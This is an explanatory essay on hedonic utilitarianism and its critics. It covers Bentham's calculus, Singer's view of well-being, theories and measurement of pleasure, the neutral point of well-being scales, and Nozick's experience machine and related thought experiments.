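# Hedonic Utilitarianism, Its Critics and Peter Singer's View of Well-Being

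## What hedonic utilitarianism claims

Hedonic utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one, among those open to a person at the time, that leads to the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Every being that can feel pleasure or pain counts equally, so a hen's pain matters as much as an equal pain in a child. Many writers call the view hedonistic or classical utilitarianism. The English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham gave it its first systematic form in 1789. Its best-known living defender is Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher whose books on animals and global poverty are read well beyond philosophy. Until about 2014, Singer thought that what counts is whether people and animals get what they prefer.

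Few philosophers have joined him. Most think that knowledge, friendship or contact with reality can increase well-being (how good a life is for the one who lives it) even when they bring no extra pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, this is the main reason so few endorse hedonistic utilitarianism, and utilitarian theories with other accounts of well-being are about as popular as their leading rivals.

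### The separate claims

Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, splits the theory into three claims. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, gets to eleven. Five are enough to show where the disputes lie:

1. Consequentialism: whether an act is right depends only on its consequences.
2. Welfarism: consequences are better or worse only because of the well-being in them.
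3. Equal consideration: a given amount of well-being matters the same, whoever has it.
4. Aggregation: the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it.
5. Hedonism: well-being is pleasure minus pain.

Each claim conflicts with something that many people believe. Consequentialism implies that a promise has no moral weight of its own, and that breaking it is wrong only because of the effects on people. Welfarism implies that a beautiful thing nobody will ever see has no value. Equal consideration rules out giving extra weight to one's own children or to the worst off. Aggregation allows many small gains to outweigh one person's heavy loss. Utilitarians also need a rule for judging acts by the value of their outcomes. The usual rule is that only the best available act is right, though some utilitarians now prefer to rank acts from better to worse without drawing a line between right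 and wrong.

Most pairs of such claims are logically independent, as Sinnott-Armstrong points out, so a person can drop hedonism and stay a utilitarian. A preference utilitarian does this by adding up satisfied preferences instead of pleasures. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore added beauty and knowledge to pleasure and told people to maximise the lot, a view that goes by the name of ideal utilitarianism. (Some philosophers would not call it utilitarian at all, if the beauty is supposed to be good even when it is good for nobody.)

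One can also accept hedonism and reject utilitarianism. Aristippus, who founded the Cyrenaic school in ancient Greece, thought pleasure was the ultimate good and advised each person to pursue their own. Someone else might agree that well-being is pleasure but still refuse to kill one person to save five. Heathwood also mentions that it may not be good for wicked people to be well off. A hedonist who thinks this can accept that a wicked person's pleasures are good for that person but deny that they make the world better.

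An objection to the whole theory may therefore not count against its hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone has murdered a child in a small town, the lack of a suspect is setting off large-scale ethnic violence, and the only way to stop it is to execute an innocent friend in public. A hedonic utilitarian must approve of the execution if it would produce the most happiness, and a preference utilitarian must also approve if enough people want the violence to stop. If the case refutes anything, it refutes consequentialism or aggregation, and hedonism about well-being could still be true.

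### Kinds of hedonism

In philosophy, a hedonist about well-being cares about the long-run balance of pleasure over pain, so she may study all winter for an exam. She counts both bodily and mental pleasures and pains, including the pleasure of a massage or a fond memory and the pain of a stubbed toe or the news of a death. This differs from the everyday sense of the word, in which a hedonist chases pleasures without much thought for tomorrow or for other people.

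Psychological hedonism is a separate doctrine, which claims that only the prospect of pleasure or pain ever moves anyone to act. Bentham combined it with the ethical claim in the opening lines of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, where pain and pleasure both "point out what we ought to do" and "determine what we shall do". But a person can accept the ethical claim without the psychological one. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, notes that the classical utilitarian Henry Sidgwick did so. Soldiers have thrown themselves on grenades to save their comrades, and it is hard to believe that every one of them was seeking pleasure. Such cases count against psychological hedonism, but they have no bearing on what makes a life good for the person living it.

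In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Roger Crisp also distinguishes, within hedonism about well-being, the question of what well-being consists in from the question of why pleasure is good for us. Someone could answer "pleasure" to the first and "because pleasure fulfils our nature" to the second. A thoroughgoing hedonist says that pleasure is good for us only because it is pleasant.

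### The rival accounts of well-being

The standard classification of theories of well-being comes from Parfit (1984), who distinguished three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his *Reasons and Persons*. On hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is whatever would make his life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever would best fulfil his desires over his whole life. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes moral goodness, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. The bad things include betrayal, loss of liberty and the enjoyment of sadistic pleasure.

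Deception shows how these theories differ. Suppose a man's friends privately despise him, but he never finds out, and his days feel exactly as they would if the friendship were real. A hedonist must judge that he has lost nothing. A desire theorist will judge that he is worse off if, like most people, he wanted not to be deceived. An objective list theorist can agree that he is worse off, but holds that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them, whereas the desire theorist thinks it is bad for him because he does not want it.

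Desire theories need some limits. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease that seems fatal and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. If every fulfilled desire made one's life better, this recovery would have benefited Parfit, which he found implausible. He suggested counting only desires about one's own life. Other desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if properly informed, since a man who wants to drink from the glass in front of him may not know that it holds acid.

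In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood calls this classification orthodox and close to exhaustive, though it may leave out theories on which a good life realises the person's values, as distinct from their desires. There are also hybrid theories, on which a life goes well when a person enjoys or wants things that are worth enjoying or wanting. The boundaries between these theories can also depend on one's theory of pleasure. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood argues that pleasure itself is a kind of satisfied desire, so the best version of hedonism and the best version of the desire theory are the same view.

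### Bentham's sum

Bentham wanted lawmakers to be able to estimate how much good or harm an act would do. In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he listed seven circumstances to consider: the intensity of a pleasure or pain, its duration, its certainty, its nearness in time, its fecundity (the chance that more of the same kind will follow), its purity (the chance that the opposite kind will not follow) and its extent (the number of people it reaches). The lawmaker starts with one person, adds up the pleasures the act would give her, both first and later ones, adds up the pains, and takes the balance. He then does the same for everyone else the act affects and combines the balances.

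In modern notation, let hᵢ(t) stand for how pleasant or unpleasant individual *i*'s experience is at time *t* if someone performs act *a*. The number is positive for pleasure, negative for pain and zero at the neutral level, where the moment is neither good nor bad for the one who has it. The value of the act is then

V(a) = Σᵢ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt

The integral is the area under one individual's curve, so an hour at intensity 4 counts as much as two hours at intensity 2. The sum adds these areas across all individuals. An act is right if no alternative has a higher V.

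Most of Bentham's list fits into this one line. Intensity is the height of the curve, duration is its length, and extent is the number of curves. Fecundity and purity need no separate term because the curve already includes later pleasures and pains. Bentham noted that these two are strictly properties of the act, not of the pleasure. To account for certainty when the outcome is unknown, one multiplies the total for each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Only nearness is left out, since a pleasure next year covers the same area as an equal pleasure tomorrow. Its distance matters only to the extent that it makes the pleasure less likely to occur.

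Suppose a nurse on a night ward has three patients. She can either set up a two-hour film, which Ana and Ben would enjoy, or spend the time getting Clara's pain under control. Treatment would shorten Clara's pain from four hours to one. Without the film, Ana and Ben will be mildly bored.

| | Set up the film | Treat Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 for 2 hours = +6 | −1 for 2 hours = −2 |
| Ben | +3 for 2 hours = +6 | −1 for 2 hours = −2 |
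| Clara | −6 for 4 hours = −24 | −6 for 1 hour = −6 |
| Total | −12 | −10 |

On this view, treating Clara is right even though two of the three patients do better with the film. Sinnott-Armstrong finds the old slogan about the greatest happiness of the greatest number misleading because an option can be better for most people and still produce a lower total. But if the film, and the boredom without it, lasted three hours, the totals would be −6 for the film and −12 for the treatment, and the nurse ought to leave Clara in pain.

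If the treatment in the two-hour film example might fail, leaving Clara to suffer the full four hours, the expected total for treating her is −28 + 18p, where *p* is the probability of success. This is better than −12 only if *p* is above 8/9. If the chance of success is 95 per cent and the nurse treats Clara but the treatment fails, a utilitarian who goes by actual consequences has to call the nurse's act wrong, while one who goes by expected consequences calls it right. There is a good case that they are answering different questions, the first about what would have been best and the second about what it made sense to do.

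A preference utilitarian could use the same table and arithmetic with different numbers. For example, the numbers in Clara's row would change if she would rather be in pain than take a drug that clouds her mind.

### A standard, not a routine

No nurse works like this, and hardly any utilitarian thinks she should. The theory is a standard of rightness, an account of what makes acts right, and people can use a different method to decide what to do. The ward may do best over the years with a simple rule of treating pain first, even if on some nights the film would have produced a better total, because calculating takes time and tired people make mistakes. Bentham did not expect the process to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment", but he wanted people to keep it in view. Rule utilitarians go further and hold that an act is right because it fits the rules whose general acceptance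 would be best. For Bentham's kind of utilitarian, the rule is only a guide, and an act that follows it can still be wrong.

Sidgwick applied this distinction to utilitarianism itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism*, he reasoned that if people in general would be happier not believing in utilitarianism, utilitarians should keep its truth to themselves and teach some other morality. This is consistent, even if it seems sinister, because teaching a moral theory is an act with consequences like any other.

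The distinction answers the complaint that nobody has time to do the calculations, but not the deeper worry that different people's pleasures might have no common scale. That would undermine the standard itself, because there would be no totals to compare.

### A short history

Parts of the theory are old. In China in the fifth or fourth century BCE, Mozi urged impartial concern for everyone, but he wanted to promote order, wealth and a large population rather than pleasure. Epicurus held that only pleasure is good in itself, but his advice was about one's own tranquillity. The phrase "the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers" appeared in English in 1725, in a book by Francis Hutcheson. Through the eighteenth century, a line of Anglican writers taught that God wills the general happiness and that heaven would reward people who gave up their own happiness for others. Bentham's theory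 did not rely on God, so he could not offer that reason for making the sacrifice.

John Stuart Mill followed Bentham and, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), ranked some pleasures above others in quality as well as amount. Sidgwick came next with *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* describes that book as in many ways the high point of the classical tradition and says it set the terms of most of the twentieth-century debate. On Sumner's reconstruction, all three philosophers reasoned that individual welfare is the only thing desirable as an end, that welfare is happiness, and that happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain. They concluded that pleasure is the only thing desirable as an end. If Sumner is right, they cared about welfare first and valued pleasure because of their theory of what welfare is. A later utilitarian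 could therefore change the theory of welfare and keep most of the rest.

Many philosophers rejected hedonism in the twentieth century. Moore attacked it in 1903 and proposed a longer list of goods in its place. Later in the century R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, held that moral judgments are prescriptions, not statements of fact. He derived a utilitarianism of preferences from that view, and Singer followed him. In 1992 Sumner wrote that hedonism had "all but disappeared from the scene".

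It has since returned as a minority view with able defenders. Torbjörn Tännsjö published a defence of hedonistic utilitarianism in 1998, Fred Feldman rebuilt hedonism on a new account of pleasure in 2004, and Crisp defended it in 2006. Singer and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek reconsidered Sidgwick's arguments in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) replies to critics including Crisp and Parfit. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) still presents hedonistic utilitarianism as his current position and preference utilitarianism as one he has abandoned.

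## What pleasure is and whether it can be measured

Bentham's calculation requires a number for how good or bad each moment feels. The obvious way to get one is to ask the person having the experience, but this works only if she can find the answer by introspection. Most people can tell that a massage is pleasant and a stubbed toe is not, but it is much harder to tell whether enjoying a massage has any feeling in common with enjoying a good joke or a letter from a friend. If it doesn't, a hedonist who adds up pleasures may be adding up things of different kinds.

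### One feeling or many

According to felt-quality theories, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. In some versions, all pleasures share one distinctive feeling. Other versions appeal to a "hedonic tone", a good or bad way of feeling that any experience can have, whatever else is in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, Bentham, Mill and Moore all took pleasure to be a feeling. The idea is intuitive. When someone twists an ankle, the hurt seems to be in the experience itself, before she forms any opinion of it.

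The main objection is that pleasures vary too much to share a single feeling. Feldman imagines a man lying on a beach, enjoying the warmth on his skin and the smell of the salt air. The warmth feels nothing like the smell. The pleasures of reading a poem or sitting with an old friend resemble neither, and they have no location in the body. Moore and others assumed that there is a feeling of "pleasure itself", but Feldman writes in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* that "there simply is no such feeling".

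Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) defends the older view that enjoyment has a special feeling tone. Crisp agrees that nobody will find a tingle or sweetness common to all enjoyments, but he compares enjoyment to colour. Red and blue share no shade, yet seeing either is an experience of colour. In the same way, enjoying the beach and enjoying the poem are two ways of feeling good. Ben Bramble, who also holds a felt-quality theory, thinks the comparison fails because experiences of red and blue may have in common only that they are visual, whereas pleasures can come through any of the senses or none.

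Shelly Kagan compares pleasure to loudness, which is a dimension along which all sounds vary, not a kind of sound. Bramble replies that a tune can't be heard once its volume reaches zero, whereas the experience of sitting in a park can continue after the pleasure has gone. This objection is more of a problem for the comparison with loudness than for the idea that pleasure is a dimension. Moen (2013), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, treats pleasure and pain as opposite sides of a single dimension. An experience could fall in the middle of such a dimension, neither pleasant nor painful, without disappearing.

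Bramble's own theory keeps the idea of a single distinctive feeling but divides it into tiny pieces scattered through an experience. Each piece is too faint to pick out, so people who search for the feeling should expect to miss it. Lin (2020), in *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure*, denies that the warmth on the beach is itself a pleasure. On his account, a sensory pleasure is a sensation plus its pleasantness. The warmth and the smell are different sensations, but their pleasantness can be exactly alike.

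Lin's reply shows that comparing whole experiences cannot settle whether all pleasures share a common feeling. It doesn't show that the pleasant parts of those experiences are alike, and introspection may not be reliable enough to tell us whether they are. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes washing the dishes when his wife remarks that he seems angry. He looks inward, sincerely finds no anger, and is wrong. If people can miss their own anger, their failure to find a common feeling in all pleasures is weak evidence that none exists, and Crisp's report that he does find one is also weak evidence.

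### Pleasure as an attitude

Attitudinal theories avoid the problem by denying that pleasures need to feel alike. For Feldman, a sensory pleasure is a sensation that a person has while being pleased that she is having it. Being pleased is a basic attitude, not defined in terms of any other, and it can also have objects other than sensations, as when a mother is pleased that her daughter has passed an exam. Heathwood uses desire instead. On his view, a sensation is a pleasure if, while it lasts, the person believes she is having it and wants to be having it for its own sake. The warmth and the sea air are then both pleasures because the man on the beach wants to be feeling them, even if they feel nothing alike.

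These theories also explain why pleasure attracts us. J. N. Findlay argued in 1961 that if pleasure were just another quality of experience, like loudness, it would be a "gross, empirical accident" that everyone seeks it. On Heathwood's theory it is no accident, because nothing is a pleasure unless someone wants it. A felt-quality theorist can answer that people seek pleasure because they recognise that it is good. This answer fits the case of an ascetic who knows that a warm bath would be pleasant but thinks such pleasures worthless and does not want one. It explains less well why a cat laps milk, unless cats have some sense of what is good.

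Unnoticed discomfort is harder for the attitudinal theorist to explain. Daniel Haybron, a philosopher who writes on happiness, asks us to imagine someone living with a refrigerator whose whine she eventually stops noticing. When the compressor stops, the silence is glorious. Haybron thinks the whine had been making her experience worse all along. If so, she had an unpleasant experience but no attitude towards it, since people can't dislike an experience they are entirely unaware of.

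An attitudinal theorist might say that the experience was unpleasant because she would have disliked it had she been aware of it. But some experiences change when we attend to them. A pianist absorbed in playing may lose the pleasure by stopping to notice it. Feldman and Heathwood answer this objection in very different ways, and Bramble (2019) argues in *Unknown pleasures* that neither answer works. Other defenders of the attitudinal approach deny that there was any discomfort before the noise stopped. This seems possible to me, because relief at the silence is evidence of a contrast, which can come from a new pleasure as well as from the end of an old pain.

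Moods without an object raise a different difficulty. A man may wake up cheerful, but not about anything. Feldman could say that the man is pleased to be feeling as he does, but the cheerfulness seems to come before that pleasure. Heathwood's theory requires a belief about one's own sensations, which a baby or a hen may be unable to form. He could require a simpler kind of awareness instead, and utilitarians who want to count a hen's pleasure would need that change.

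Feldman also says that attitudinal pleasures "need not have any feel". Critics can object that if the attitude can occur without any particular feeling, two people could feel exactly the same while one was experiencing pleasure and the other pain. If the attitude always brings a certain feeling with it, the attitudinal theorist has to explain what all those feelings have in common, and so faces the objection from variety again.

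### Liking and wanting

Brain research offers evidence about pleasure that does not depend on how well people introspect. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, distinguish liking a reward from wanting it. Researchers study liking in animals by watching their faces. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar, much as apes and newborn babies do, and gapes and shakes its head at a bitter taste. Drugs that block dopamine, long regarded as the brain's pleasure chemical, make animals seek food less. But the animals still lick their lips at sweet tastes, even after researchers completely destroy the relevant dopamine pathways.

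Opioid drugs can change liking itself. When researchers injected them into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the rat's brain, the rats' liking reactions to sugar at least doubled. An injection further back in the same structure halved those reactions but still made the rats keener to eat. So an animal can want a food more while liking it less. Addiction seems to follow a similar pattern in people. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (2019) describes addicts whose wanting stays extreme long after the drug has stopped giving them pleasure.

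For a hedonist, this makes choices an unreliable measure of pleasure. It does not refute Heathwood, because the wanting in these experiments is a pull towards a reward, while his theory concerns a desire for a sensation already present.

Berridge and Kringelbach also report that food, sex, music, art and the sight of loved ones activate very similar brain regions. Activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, closely tracks pleasure. It falls as people eat their fill of a food and enjoy it less, although the taste stays the same. These findings make it more plausible that different pleasures have something in common. But brain scans show only correlations, and patients who have lost much of this part of the brain still report happiness. Attitudinal theorists can also argue that the shared activity reflects a shared attitude.

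Liking reactions do not always come with a feeling. Images shown too briefly for people to notice can trigger these reactions and change behaviour, even though people report no pleasure. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, uses "pleasure" only for pleasant experience and sets aside any pleasures that are not experiences. Most hedonists would presumably do the same. But scientists call a reaction unconscious when the person reports no feeling, and on Haybron's view she might have a feeling she has not noticed.

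### Pain in memory

Even someone who can report her feelings accurately as they occur may misjudge them afterwards. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put one hand in cold water for a short trial and the other hand for a long one. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds, during which the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C, which was still painful but less so. The researchers varied the order of the trials and didn't tell the students that the trials would differ.

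The students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the average was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. The long trial's average then fell by about 2.7 points as the water warmed, so the end was still unpleasant. When the students had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 did so.

On average the students judged correctly which trial was longer, so forgetting how long the trials lasted does not explain the result. They seem to have judged each trial by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. If the worst moment came at 60 seconds, this gives about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. The sum that Bentham wanted is higher for the long trial. If the discomfort fell steadily, the last half-minute added 30 seconds at an average of about 7, or 210 point-seconds.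 The explanation also fits the 11 students who felt little or no improvement as the water warmed, of whom 6 chose the short trial and 5 the long one.

The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. The length of the procedure did not significantly affect how bad they later said it had been. The doctors and nurses who watched were no better at taking its length into account.

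Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. A critic of hedonism could reply that an episode that improves is better as a whole than the sum of its moments, but the students mentioned no advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. I find the researchers' reading more convincing, at least for a minute or so of cold water. Memories can still matter to a hedonist. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether doctors should prolong a painful procedure so that it ends more gently and patients judge it less bad. A hedonic utilitarian would have to weigh the added pain against the later effects of a better memory, such as less dread of the next appointment.

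### The unit and the rate of exchange

If memory distorts the total, it is better to record feelings as they happen. In experience sampling, a phone or pager prompts people at random times to rate how they feel. Multiplying the average rating by the length of the period gives an estimate of the area under Bentham's curve.

The estimate makes sense only if the scale has a constant unit, so that going from 2 to 3 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Ranking moments from worst to best is not enough. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's (1993) example of equally painful daily injections, nine injections involve two injections' worth more suffering than seven. But counting injections gives no way to compare one with a toothache. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares ways of improving lives, found tentative evidence in its pilot study *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*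 that people use survey scales in roughly equal steps, though it describes its findings as indicative only.

Different people must also use the unit in the same way. Berridge and Kringelbach note that someone who has been through childbirth or a severe injury may rate a pain differently from someone whose worst pain was a sprained wrist. Their ratings could differ even if the pain felt the same to both.

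Weighing pleasure against pain also requires an exchange rate between them. The earlier nurse example assumed that one point of pain cancels one point of pleasure. If each point of pain or boredom instead counts for λ points of pleasure, the film is worth 12 − 24λ and treating Clara is worth −10λ, so treatment is better only if λ is above 6/7. Reducing the weight of pain by 15 per cent would therefore make the film the better choice. One could ask people how long a headache they would accept for an evening at a concert, but their answers would reflect what they want and what they remember, both of which can differ from what they feel.

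If Moen is right that pleasure and pain are two sides of one dimension, there is at least a correct rate to discover. Crisp, in Oxford University Press's *Is pleasure all that matters?*, suggests that because the same brain circuits are used for both, the hedonist's idea of a balance is supported "to some extent". Evidence since then supports only a modest version of this idea. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) scanned 58 people while fluids containing chocolate or capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, flowed into their mouths. Throughout, the participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. Seven of the 48 brain regions that the researchers examined held information about both pleasure and pain.

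Lee and colleagues then used those seven regions to predict how strong a good or bad feeling was and where it lay on a scale from bad to good. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.25 for strength and only 0.11 for position on the scale. Both predictions also did better than chance in a separate group of 62 people. The balance of pleasure over pain depends on position, which was harder to predict than strength.

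The study also cannot show how much pleasure would offset a given amount of displeasure. The capsaicin was more unpleasant than the chocolate was pleasant, so before making these predictions the researchers matched the two sets of ratings and converted each to ranks from 1 to 10. This procedure sets the top rank for chocolate equal to the top rank for capsaicin.

Other studies give conflicting evidence on whether the brain has such a line. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* (2020) found only one region where activity followed a straight line from negative to positive. Researchers have linked that region to number lines in general, so it may have more to do with quantities than with feelings. *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence* (2025) finds candidates both for circuits that put different stimuli on a common scale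 of good and bad and for circuits that connect particular stimuli directly to responses. *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction* (2026) describes the circuits for reward and aversion as partially overlapping. None of this work shows how much chocolate would make up for a given amount of capsaicin.

### Where zero lies

Many decisions don't require knowing where the neutral level is. If every rating is too high by the same amount *c*, the total is too high by *c* times the number of person-hours it covers. This error cancels out when two options involve the same people for the same time, but not when an act changes how long people live or how many people there are.

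*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects attempts to find the neutral level by asking people. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What the researchers asked about | Neutral level | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK |
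| Trading length of life against its quality | 2.00 | 75, UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| Preferring to be alive rather than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| The minimum acceptable for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

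The average is 2.82, but it combines answers to very different questions, and some of the surveys used scales that mix several kinds of well-being. The choice of neutral level makes a large difference to the calculated value of saving a life. Dupret and Plant consider someone who would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10. Saving her life is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 points if the neutral level is 5, and 150 points if it is 2. The lowest and highest estimates in the table would give about 193 and 28 points.

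Many of these surveys measure life satisfaction rather than pleasure. In the best-known question, described in Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction*, people picture a ladder with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, and place themselves on it. Someone can place herself high because her children are doing well and her work matters to her, even if she is anxious most days. As the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) explains, such judgements fit a theory on which well-being depends on people's desires about their lives as a whole. Ratings of momentary feeling match hedonism more closely. The two measures usually lead to the same conclusions about what is good for people, but a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises momentary happiness.

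Dupret and Plant argue that a hedonist should put the zero point at 5 on a happiness scale whose midpoint means "neither happy nor unhappy". On a life-satisfaction scale, each person may get to decide when life is worth continuing, and people tend to give a much lower number. Dupret and Plant suggest that the two results could be compatible if a person at about 2 on life satisfaction would have neutral happiness on average. Experience sampling could test this by recording how people with very low life satisfaction feel from hour to hour.

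## Imagined cases: goods other than pleasure

Suppose researchers solved these problems and could accurately measure every life's pleasure balance, the pleasure in it minus the pain. If hedonism about well-being is true, any two lives with the same balance are equally good for the people who live them. A single pair with equal balances but unequal well-being would refute hedonism, so critics look for a pair in which one life is plainly better for the person who lives it.

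Both sides accept this logic, but they disagree about whether anyone can tell, just by imagining two lives, that one is better for the person living it.

### Nozick's machine

In the most famous case, the life with more pleasure is the one critics think is worse. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she is floating in a tank. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While in the tank, she believes it is all real. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

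In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick offered the machine for the rest of one's life, supplied by "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy". The user forgets having made the choice. In the 1974 version, even a hedonist might refuse because waking to the truth every two years would be miserable, and the new version removes that reason. Nozick also clarified that he was asking whether plugging in would give someone the best possible life, or one tied for best, not whether it would be better than a life of torture.

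Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, finds that readers often miss this. Many of her students say plugging in might be a good option for a homeless orphan with little hope of a better life. They may be right, but their answer does not defend hedonism. Someone who thinks happiness and contact with reality both matter can agree that a happy life in the machine is better than a wretched one outside it.

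Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. We want to do things, such as write a novel or make a friend, and not only feel as if we had done them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has spent years in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. And the machine confines us to a reality that people have made, with nothing deeper to discover. Nozick then imagined further machines to meet these desires. One would turn us into whatever sort of person we wished to be, and another would produce any result in the world that we would have produced ourselves. He thought we would still refuse, perhaps because we want to live our own lives in contact with reality. He added that until we know what this further good is and whether it matters for animals too, we cannot claim that animals' experiences alone limit what we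 may do to them.

### From refusal to a theory of well-being

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that hedonism's falsity does not follow from the fact that most people would refuse to plug in, because that argument moves from what most people value to what is valuable. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, traces the mistake to two senses of the word "matter". Reality matters to us in the sense that we care about it, but to refute hedonism it would also have to make our lives better for us.

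Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have added a powerfully addictive chemical to cigarettes. Almost everyone wants to smoke for its own sake, though nobody enjoys it, and everybody refuses a cure. Smoking hardly seems good for these people, so even something that nearly everyone wants can do them no good. But a desire that comes from a drug is a special case, and Silverstein accepts that what we want is still some evidence of what is good for us.

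A better version of the argument treats people's refusal as something to explain. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set it out in two main steps:

1. Most reasonable people prefer reality to the machine, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
2. The best explanation of why reality matters to them for its own sake is that it is good for them in itself.

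If both explanations are right, hedonism is false. The first is wrong if people refuse for some other reason, such as fear that the machine will break down or a liking for things as they are. Experimenters have since tried to measure how common such reasons are. The second is wrong if people care about reality for its own sake rather than because it is good for them. Hawkins says she would refuse because she would never learn what became of the people she loves. She would want to know this even if knowing were not good for her.

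A critic who wanted to set aside refusals like hers and count only the self-interested ones would already need a theory of well-being to tell them apart, and his opponent would not accept the theory he chose.

Hedonic utilitarians also have a moral reason to stay out of the tank. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who stays outside might persuade two or more others to plug in, which would add more happiness than plugging in herself. She can therefore believe that the machine would be best for her and still think it wrong to enter. Nozick specified that other people can plug in too, but not that they all have, so his instructions do not entirely remove this reason.

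In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) doubts that the usual hedonist replies fully explain our reluctance to enter the machine, and suggests that life in it might not be the most pleasant life. Real affection shows in countless small gestures and well-timed remarks, which actors could not keep up for years. Nobody in the machine loves its user, so it may be unable to give her the full pleasures of love and friendship.

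This changes the example, because Nozick specified that the machine provides the experience of loving and being loved. Bramble answers that it is easy to specify this but much harder to grasp how it could happen, and that our reactions are worth very little unless we grasp it. He accepts that plugging in would be best if the machine really could provide those pleasures. His defence therefore depends on doubting that we can imagine the case properly.

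### Lives that feel the same

Several philosophers now compare two completed lives instead of asking whether anyone would plug into the experience machine. In Crisp's version, on Oxford University Press's blog, a composer becomes famous for her innovative work and lives a long life among family and friends who love her. A neuroscientist records all her brain activity, kidnaps a baby and plays the recording back to the child, whose whole life then feels exactly like the composer's. A hedonist has to say both lives are equally good for the people who live them. Many readers think the composer's real achievements and friendships make her life better.

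Hawkins retells the case with twins. Molly lives happily in the real world until she is 100, while her sister Polly spends the same 100 years in a machine that gives her matching experiences. Neither the twins nor the reader makes a choice. Both lives are over, so there is no future breakdown to fear and no present life to give up.

Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, argues from a similar pair. As Weijers and Nicholls present the case, the man in the machine has nobody who cares about him or depends on him. The argument is that the man outside is better off, which he would not be if hedonism were true, so hedonism is false. Lin regards this as some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

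If the argument works, it also refutes every other theory on which only states of mind contribute to well-being. Older objections were narrower. Hawkins mentions Sigmund Freud, who in his last illness preferred thinking in torment to taking painkillers that dulled his thoughts. If he chose well, there may be more to a good state of mind than pleasure, but he was still choosing between states of mind. Molly and Polly have the same thoughts as well as the same pleasures, so if one is better off, the reason must be something other than her state of mind.

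Shelly Kagan imagines a deceived businessman rather than a machine. In Weijers and Nicholls's version, two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, thriving firms and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner was robbing the firm. Their lives felt the same, but the deceived man's seems much worse.

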